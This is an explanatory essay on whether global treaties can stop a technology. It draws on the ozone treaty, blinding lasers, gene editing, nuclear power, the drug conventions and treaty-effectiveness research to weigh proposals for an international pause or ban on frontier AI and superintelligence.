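# Can global regulation stop a technology? What the ozone treaty and other international bans show about enforcement

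## The question and the terms it needs

A worldwide ban on a technology is a rule against making, using or developing it that nearly all capable states accept. Most such bans concern weapons. A well-known exception is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which every country eventually agreed to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Some researchers and campaigners now want governments to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, before it produces superintelligence. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Critics often object that governments cannot stop a technology, and supporters of a halt often cite the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample.

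*The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists past agreements, starting with the Montreal Protocol, as evidence that a treaty on AI is possible. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites ozone and arms control only to show that the measures in a draft treaty to halt AI development have precedents "to some extent". The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Aaron Scher works. He says AI differs from these precedents in that private companies build it, much of the world does not yet regard it as dangerous, and far more money is involved. He compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion share value of Nvidia, the leading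 designer of AI chips. Because the size of a market and the value of a company are different quantities, the real gap is not the ratio of those figures, and he roughly guesses that it is a factor of about thirty.

Critics think the ozone case proves very little. When Tom Dlal marked the treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, a reader objected that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, very few plants and easy substitutes. Another reader answered that AI is concentrated too, in a handful of laboratories. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* argues instead that substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments decided to restrict the gases, and that the threat of deep cuts drove firms to develop them.

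So the two camps disagree about ozone as well as AI. Asking what a ban has to get right, and how each part went in cases where the outcome is known, is more useful than calling the treaty a triumph or an easy case, which settles neither dispute. Answering those questions requires some terms.

### Kinds of ban

The simplest case is a permanent ban that applies equally to every party, meaning every state that has formally accepted the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its parties to develop or keep chemical weapons. A phase-out reaches the same end through scheduled cuts over years, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

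A moratorium lasts until a set date or until some condition is met. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, asks for one. He backs a coalition that wants work on superintelligence to stop until scientists broadly agree that it can go ahead safely and the public strongly supports it. The draft treaty from Scher's group, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is also a moratorium, since it would hold development back until it can be done safely. The American bill that Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* would instead make the prohibition permanent, though only a treaty could extend it to other countries.

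Under non-proliferation, some states keep the technology and the rest forgo it. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any in exchange for access to civil nuclear energy.

Each of these arrangements gives different states reason to object. States without the technology can complain that non-proliferation keeps them behind. A moratorium avoids that complaint if it applies to everyone, but someone has to decide when the conditions for lifting it have been met, and the state most eager to restart will not want its rival to make that decision.

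### One factory, four activities

Suppose a treaty bans a solvent, and a factory in a member country used to make a thousand tonnes of it a year.

Monitoring is gathering information. An inspector counts the tankers of raw material at the gate and reads the electricity meter, a satellite photographs the yard, and the government files a yearly return. None of this amounts to a finding. Verification is the judgement that somebody draws from the information. An analyst at the treaty's secretariat sees that the return puts output at zero while the plant has bought enough raw material for six hundred tonnes. There may be an innocent explanation, because the same raw material may go into a permitted product. The analyst has to decide whether the country has kept its obligations. (The country, because states are the parties to a treaty and factories are not.)

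Compliance depends on what the plant actually does. If it has stopped making the solvent, the country complies, even if the owner has never heard of the treaty and stopped because a cheaper product ruined the plant's sales. A high rate of compliance is therefore weaker evidence that a ban works than it seems. Enforcement is whatever others do to make a violator stop or to deter the next one, such as refusing to sell the country the raw material or cutting off other trade.

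Real institutions divide the work in roughly this way. Members of the Montreal Protocol report data on ozone-depleting substances every year, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that these reports are used to check compliance with the controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible verification authority for AI, perhaps a technical body with staff from some of the member states, whose inspectors would do the monitoring. Each activity can also fail separately. Inspectors may gather excellent data but nobody may dare to reach a verdict, or a correct verdict may come after the plant has sold its stock.

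### How a treaty binds

A treaty binds a state only with that state's consent. By signing, a government shows that it intends to join and agrees not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It commits to the terms only when it ratifies the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it (65 for the Chemical Weapons Convention), and even then it binds only the states that have accepted it. By Hunt's figure, 98% of the world's nations have now ratified that convention, so the other 2% are not bound by it.

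Most treaties also let a member leave after giving notice. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change, and that its exit took effect exactly a year later. A ban can therefore lose a member without any rule being broken, and the remaining members may have only the notice period to prepare. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout" when a state leaves or breaks a ban and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond.

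States' consent also matters before a treaty exists. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Nearly 100 of them wanted legally binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the talks require every member state to agree, and the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding limits. The majority that wanted rules could still write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind states that did not join.

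No world police force exists to enforce treaties. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such action. In practice, enforcement falls to other states, at their own expense. This encourages free-riding, which means gaining from others' restraint or effort while contributing none. Every treaty member would like a cheat punished but would prefer that another state gave up its trade with the cheat.

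### What goes into frontier AI

Engineers set up a frontier model as an enormous network of adjustable numbers, rather than writing it line by line. Computers then repeatedly adjust those numbers using huge quantities of data, a process called training. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). The H100, an Nvidia chip in common use for AI, can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second. Take 50,000 such chips, assume that they reach 40% of that speed, and run them for a hundred days:

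50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

A compute cap is a legal upper limit on this total for any one model. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so Scher's group would restrict AI research as well as large training runs.

Chips in these numbers are hard to hide. Scher compares the power draw of one H100 to that of an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 uses as much as a fair-sized town. The chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Scher speculates that about three factories in the world produce the central component.

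It is harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible pause, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. Gan notes that the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or carry out safety research. Something with both permitted and forbidden uses is called dual-use, and AI is unusually dual-use.

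Only a few companies can make AI models at or near the frontier. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counted three to five in the United States and one in China, DeepSeek. Anthropic, which has a stake in the competition, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argues that democracies must keep their lead in it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

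### The case against a global ban

The objection that a ban on frontier AI would never work is usually stated in a single sentence, but it is easier to test when broken into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some capable state will refuse to join.
2. If a member cheats, the others will not detect it in time.
3. If they do detect it, they will not make the cheat stop.
4. Even a ban that works at first will decay.

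Therefore a ban can at most delay the technology.

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, relies mainly on the first premise. It calls bans and pauses largely futile because many nations will not agree to them, and adds that no major power will restrict itself while adversaries advance "either overtly or covertly". The word "capable" matters a lot here, because a ban would be little affected if a country with no advanced chips and no way of getting them refused to join, but would fail if the United States or China refused.

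The important words in the second premise are "in time". In Gan's model, two countries both gain from a mutual pause, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither falls behind the other. Each still has an incentive to advance secretly while the other pauses. Whether it tries depends on the response window, the time its rival has to act on a secret advance. If that window is too short, the rival will be too late to respond even if it correctly detects the advance.

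On the third premise, Scher himself asks what to do about a country that stops following the rules or never joins, and he considers measures ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. The harsher measures are themselves dangerous, and R Street warns that trying to deal with one existential risk can create another, including war. A threat may not deter anyone if carrying it out would hurt the enforcers nearly as much as the country being punished.

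A treaty can decay because members leave, but an AI treaty can also decay because the technology advances while the rules stay the same. Andrea Miotti, who supports a ban and founded the campaign group ControlAI, concedes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Gan models a related effect. In his example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so the weaker country could secretly catch up in less time, even though the capability gap has not changed. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. In the model, a pause stops being worth its monitoring costs once the response window drops below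 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan's inputs are assumptions, several taken from a published scenario, and he presents the dates as illustrations. The effect itself requires only that compute keeps growing under fixed rules.

The critic's conclusion follows if any one of the four premises holds without exception, so a defender of the ban has to answer all four. If the problems were independent, a ban with an 80% chance of surviving each would have a 41% chance of surviving them all. But success on one problem can raise the odds on the others, and failure can lower them. For example, a state that trusts the monitoring has less to fear from joining, and a state that expects punishment has less reason to cheat.

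The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. The second is the closest to purely factual, because engineers can estimate how much power a training run draws, how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection, and how long a secret sprint would take. But inspectors see only what the host government lets them see, and Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman which holds that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten the security of the state that opens up. The third depends partly on whether other states control something the cheat cannot do without, which is a factual question, and partly on what they would give up to use that control. The fourth depends on the falling cost of computing, which is a fact about the technology, and on the loyalty of members, which can shift when governments change.

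The first premise is almost entirely about what states want, which depends on what they believe superintelligence would do. Scher thinks that it would destroy its owner along with everyone else if its goals were not the intended ones, so having it would give no strategic advantage. Miotti likewise argues that no country has an interest in anyone building it, including itself. R Street's prediction makes sense for governments that expect to control what they build. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that the real obstacle is a failure to understand the threat, since humanity already restricts plenty of other technologies. If that is right, persuasion alone could make the first premise false. Both sides would have to be persuaded, though, because a government that fears superintelligence may still race if it believes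 that its rival does not fear it.

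## What it means to stop a technology, and how often it has happened

Whether a ban can do more than delay a technology depends on what counts as stopping one, and people who cite precedents use "stop" for at least five outcomes. Sometimes nobody ever develops the technology, or somebody develops it but nobody uses it. A few holders may keep it while everyone else goes without, as with nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess according to *Durable institution under fire?*. A widely used technology may be phased out, as CFCs were under a treaty that covers around 100 ozone-depleting substances, according to IDOS's *World Ozone Day* (2025). Or the technology may arrive late.

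A ban can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a large achievement if the aim is to make nuclear war less likely. Limiting superintelligence to nine countries would be useless if, as supporters of an AI ban believe, the first one built would endanger everyone. They need a ban that prevents superintelligence from being built, or at least delays it for a very long time.

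### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from a distance. The US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted model, and a Chinese state firm was offering a portable one at arms fairs. In October 1995, after a campaign by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or supplying them to anyone. The Pentagon dropped its rifle-mounted laser around the same time. The protocol came into force in 1998, and no army has openly fielded such a weapon since.

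So a ban can come before a weapon is deployed, and this one did so with very little enforcement machinery. The protocol has no inspectors and no penalties. It does not forbid making the lasers, so an army could stockpile them without breaking any rule. The ban was easy to obey because it was narrow. Governments gave up a working weapon that somebody wanted to buy, but almost nothing else. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause as a side effect. Armies also had plenty of other ways to put a soldier out of action.

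### Cloned and edited people

Human cloning comes closer to never having happened, since nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the one live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a Shanghai laboratory announced cloned monkeys in 2018. No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. Negotiations at the United Nations broke down over whether to allow cloned embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. National laws explain part of the lack of known cases, but weak demand probably explains more. A failure rate that breeders might accept in sheep is intolerable in pregnant women, and infertile couples have better options.

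Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that later generations inherit, has a larger potential market because many parents would pay to spare a child a disease. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade this but carried no specific penalty, so a court jailed him in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

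AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, counts human genetic modification among the technologies that rules and taboos have held back, noting that only one researcher has done it and that he was arrested. That is a fair description of the field, but the researcher, He Jiankui, had worked quietly, and monitoring missed the only known attempt. The authorities acted only after the gene-edited twins were born.

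The restraint on embryo editing still depends on a patchwork of national rules. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. Since 2015 the United States has relied on a budget clause that stops its drug regulator from considering applications, and Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2025 three bodies representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. That year American start-ups were raising money to prepare embryo editing for use, and one, Preventive, had about $30 million. The taboo held for years when few investors wanted to challenge it, so its record is little evidence of whether it will hold now that several do.

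### American nuclear power

AI Impacts asks the reader to imagine telling somebody in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The listener would probably have expected a war or an economic collapse, and neither occurred. AI Impacts acknowledges in a note that these dates slightly exaggerate the gap. They run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, Vogtle 3, which had been under construction since 2013. A third, Watts Bar 2, took from 1973 to 2016. Even so, nuclear power fell far short of the Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 projection that it would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s.

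No law forbade reactors, but according to AI Impacts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which argues for stopping AI, gives the same explanation and describes what happened to nuclear power as regrettable. Other factors also contributed. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, borrowing became expensive, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. People can reasonably disagree about how much of the halt was due to the regulator.

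American regulation had mixed effects abroad. AI Impacts argues that it slowed reactor research everywhere, because an industry's innovation is concentrated in a few places and usually does not move elsewhere when regulation stifles it in one of them. As evidence, it notes that the "new" designs are old. An experimental molten-salt reactor in north-western China, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the late 1960s. But France, and later China, built dozens of conventional reactors during the American halt. If American regulation held back invention abroad, it did much less to hold back copying. AI Impacts also argues more generally that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread once it exists.

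The halt also ended, so it was a long delay. AI Impacts notes that most of the evidence for global pauses concerns periods of about 50 years. Matthew Barnett, a critic of an indefinite AI pause, thinks that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long but that a 1,000-year pause would take something far more drastic. AI Impacts replies that a police state would be no easier to sustain for a millennium, since people in each new generation have to be persuaded to keep any institution.

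### The drug conventions

Three United Nations conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, restrict narcotic and psychotropic drugs to medical and scientific purposes and require their parties to make trafficking a crime. Each has more than 180 parties. Getting states to join was hardly an obstacle to the drug ban, though critics regard it as the first obstacle to an AI ban.

Illegal drug production continues despite the bans. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its *World Drug Report 2025* that 316 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2023, or 6% of people aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% ten years earlier. Cocaine production reached 3,708 tonnes in 2023, about a third more than in 2022, and the number of cocaine users had risen from 17 million to 25 million in a decade.

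Demand undermines a drug ban by making it more profitable to break. When police seize a shipment or close a laboratory, the drug becomes scarcer and more expensive. Dependent users mostly keep buying, so the remaining sellers earn more. The higher profits attract replacements for the people in prison, at least until enforcement becomes severe enough to deter them.

Bans on drugs are harder to enforce because the drugs are easy to make. Thousands of small farms grow coca, and a few people in a house can make methamphetamine from chemicals with permitted industrial uses. When regulators restrict one ingredient, chemists switch to another. Some synthetic drugs are so potent that a suitcase can hold millions of doses. Even inspectors who could watch every large chemical plant in the world would miss most of this production.

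Afghanistan suppressed production in spite of that. The UN estimates that the area under opium poppy cultivation fell by about 95% within a year of the Taliban's ban in April 2022. Myanmar became the largest producer, but world output still fell by roughly three quarters, so growers elsewhere replaced only part of what Afghanistan had lost, at least at first. A ruthless government that controlled its countryside cut the opium supply more than the drug conventions had in decades.

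Defenders of drug control can also argue that the ban should be judged by how much it reduced drug use, rather than by whether drugs persist. The UN drug office estimates that the world produced more than 40,000 tonnes of opium a year around 1906, before international control began, and less than 10,000 in 2007, when the population was about four times larger. The ban may well have reduced drug use a great deal, but a reduction is not enough when the goal is that something not exist at all.

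### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

Either side of the argument can pick cases that support it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, offers a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His candidates, drawn from the documented history of technology, are inventions that came decades or centuries later than they could have and strategically promising projects that governments considered and dropped. The essay gives no rule for what qualifies and covers each case in a line or less, so the list is more a catalogue than a sample.

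Laws caused few of the delays in inventing or adopting technologies. People wove for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's shoguns, by contrast, did restrict firearms for 250 years. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach.

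Most deliberately abandoned technologies are military. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. According to Maas, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

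He infers that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and better than many people expected at the time. He also thinks his list is too short, because a machine that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all, and is easier to overlook than a new weapon or a failed treaty.

Maas sees real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in a few of these cases, though he accepts that cost, redundancy or apparent infeasibility decided some others. He anticipates the objection that nobody much wanted these technologies. When a state drops a technology because of its risks or a treaty, he says, people later tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to develop it.

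That answers the objection for some of his examples. Blinding lasers, which he does not mention, would also withstand the objection, since one army was about to buy them. Teller's bomb and nuclear-powered bombers are harder to defend as examples. A weapon meant to destroy a continent has few uses even for a ruthless government, and long-range missiles had left little need for nuclear-powered bombers.

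Later events provide a harsher test, because a technology that people really wanted should come back when circumstances change, and several on the list have. Electric cars lost out to petrol in the early twentieth century and now sell in the millions. Only the United States had given up the nuclear-powered cruise missile, cancelling its own in 1964. Russia announced one in 2018 and claimed a long test flight in October 2025. Washington dropped space-based missile interceptors in the 1990s and revived its plans for them in 2025. Maas even includes the ten-year programme to build "machines that think" that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended in the early 1990s. All of these seemed abandoned for decades but were only delayed.

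Secret work makes the count too high. AI Impacts points out that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against it. Anyone who drew up a list like Maas's in 1980 would have counted that programme as stopped. His list covers documented decisions to stop, and some of that work may also have continued in secret. Forgotten projects make the count too low, but there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

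The survey refutes the claim that humanity always builds what it can, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out attempts that failed. In 1899, for example, the European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, but gas was a standard weapon of the First World War.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) covers failures as well as successes, though for treaties in general rather than bans on technology. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically. Only about 82 of them gave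 enough detail for their results to be pooled in a meta-analysis, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The pooled studies covered 53 treaties.

To pool studies of tariffs with studies of torture, the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 in the intended direction is unlikely to be due to chance. The drawback is that a Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Trade economists often have many thousands of observations, which might explain part of what the review found.

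Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the pooled results showed no significant effect. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, report that the studies linked some treaties to worse outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that violations will have few consequences for them. They also say that many of the treaties either have not worked or have had too little rigorous study to show that they did, and treaties in the second group may still have worked.

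The review then compared how treaties hold their members to account. Provisions for transparency, oversight and complaints made no measurable difference. Outside trade and finance, the only provisions that did were for enforcement, meaning that members faced the prospect of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other authority. If this is right, inspections would do little to make a ban work unless violators also faced a penalty.

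The evidence for this finding is thin, though. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 treaties on trade and finance had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five on the environment and none of the 28 in other fields. Outside trade and finance, the finding depends on two environmental treaties, which may differ from the other 31 in many ways besides having penalties. Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions. That may be because they largely enforce themselves, since a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Violating an arms or technology ban triggers no such automatic response unless the ban's members create one.

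Two other results bear on how to negotiate a ban. Treaties negotiated in small forums did better than those negotiated in large ones, perhaps because large groups of governments weaken the text to reach consensus. Studies also found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this to mean that negotiation and publicity may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. It could equally mean that some governments improve their conduct briefly while people are watching.

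The deeper difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 60 of 100 states join a weapons ban and 3 of them later build the weapon, while 10 of the 40 outsiders do. That is 5% of members and 25% of outsiders, which looks like a strong effect. But if the 57 members that complied never wanted the weapon, the treaty stopped none of them from building it. Selection can also hide a treaty's success if the countries with the worst problem are the most likely to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that the bias is real but argue that a treaty can both screen for states likely to comply and constrain them once they join, so proof that it screens does not show that it fails to constrain.

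Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to tell whether a treaty works. No country has succeeded in making them while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Yet statistical studies of the treaty's effect disagree, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether such methods could ever identify it. A worldwide ban is even harder to evaluate, because it leaves no non-members to compare with members. A review like Hoffman's would therefore have the most trouble detecting the success of a worldwide treaty, which is the kind that supporters of an AI ban want.

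### The odds for a new ban

This record doesn't show what percentage of attempts to stop a technology succeed. Maas's cases include no failures, and most of the treaties in the PNAS review asked governments to treat people or goods differently, which is poor evidence of whether they would refrain from building a machine. Citing the review to show that an AI ban would fail overstates the evidence about as much as citing the ban on blinding lasers to show that one would work.

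The cases suggest that whether a ban works depends partly on how many people want the technology and how many can make it. States lost little by giving up blinding lasers, and few people wanted a clone. Drugs had millions of willing buyers and could come from almost anywhere, so the drug treaties failed to stop the trade even though nearly every state joined. Demand for AI looks more like demand for drugs. Maas notes that the technologies states dropped on their own often promised no profitable products along the way, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public, and he finds these features absent or weaker in AI. But AI chips depend on a handful of firms, a bottleneck that coca farming never had. There have been few products that so many people want and so few can make, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that a ban on AI would succeed or fail.

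## Why almost every country gave up CFCs

Every capable state eventually joined the ban on CFCs, contrary to the critic's first premise that some capable state will refuse to join a ban. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties: every member of the United Nations, a few other states and the European Union. For a long time that outcome looked unlikely. The European Community resisted cuts until 1987, and China and India stayed out until the early 1990s. DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, spent years arguing that the science was speculative. All of them changed position, and money was a major reason.

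### From a hypothesis to a treaty

CFCs first replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people, but by the 1970s their largest use was as the propellant in aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that the gases were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over the years they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and according to a 1971 estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would add 7,000 cases a year.

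Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the response in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs destroyed ozone was "purely speculative", but American consumers took it seriously and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and American production of CFCs for that use fell by nearly 95%. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. These changes cost little because other propellants and pump sprays already existed.

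The European Community would not follow the United States in regulating CFCs. Its public was largely indifferent, and its industry warned that regulation would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. As American output fell, Europe became the leading source of CFCs.

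Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually remove about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes around 1980. Sunstein reports that in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. When the United States returned to the subject in 1983, it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, a step that would have cost Americans almost nothing, but the Europeans refused. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts.

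Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about 40% since 1957. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, the weather or solar activity had caused it. In 1986 an international assessment led by NASA concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses worldwide. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, they had a well-developed theory and an alarming observation, but no proof that one explained the other. Research flights over Antarctica were collecting that proof in the same weeks. Sunstein thinks the hole changed the politics because it was so vivid. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its role in the talks because nobody could explain it at the time.

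DuPont had changed position in 1986. It still denied that CFCs posed an imminent danger, but it supported an international freeze on emissions and resumed its work on substitutes. Sunstein considers the reasons unclear, but the company had a reputation to protect, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American firms expected to beat foreign rivals at making replacements. That advantage depended on worldwide rules, because expensive substitutes would not sell while competitors could still offer CFCs. DuPont warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless nearly every country joined.

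In early March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont had still not accepted a ban on CFCs. Its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making them altogether.

The treaty was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed cuts of 95%, and the Europeans, who had proposed a freeze. It required a freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998, with a separate freeze on halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. By the London meeting in 1990, the European Community was pressing for a clear timetable, and ICI had recognised that it too could make money from substitutes. The parties agreed at London to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and at Copenhagen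 in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The states that signed the ozone treaty in 1987 agreed only to halve their use of a few gases over a decade. They agreed to a ban later, after firms had begun to show that they could do without those gases.

### What Washington expected to gain

President Reagan's administration disagreed about how hard to push for cuts in CFCs. The EPA favoured deep cuts, but the budget office was sceptical. In Sunstein's account, a study by the Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument in 1987. It found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or industry's cost estimate. The EPA's own figures also showed that the benefits exceeded the costs.

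| | No controls | US makes the treaty's cuts alone | All parties make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the US | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefit to the US | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The middle column shows why a country might have cut CFCs even if no other country did. On these numbers, the United States would get back about 65 times what it spent if it cut alone. Treaties often have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. The United States was the country best able to wreck the treaty, but Sunstein argues that it did not face this dilemma over ozone, because cutting CFCs was in its interest whatever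 others did.

The United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty. The EPA expected other countries' emissions to grow, so acting alone would have delayed the damage but made almost no difference by 2100. When the rest of the world took part too, the American benefit rose by $2.2 trillion at no extra American cost.

The dollar figures are not very reliable. The EPA counted skin cancers and cataracts as far ahead as 2165, so its totals depend heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit's value for each year of delay. At 2% a year, a benefit 150 years away counts for about 5% of its face value, and at 5% a year it counts for less than 0.1%. The administration's analysts chose a fairly low rate. Sunstein also gives rough figures for the whole world up to 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs.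 Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone over its longer period. Both calculations still put the benefits far above the costs, and Sunstein's argument requires only that officials believed this.

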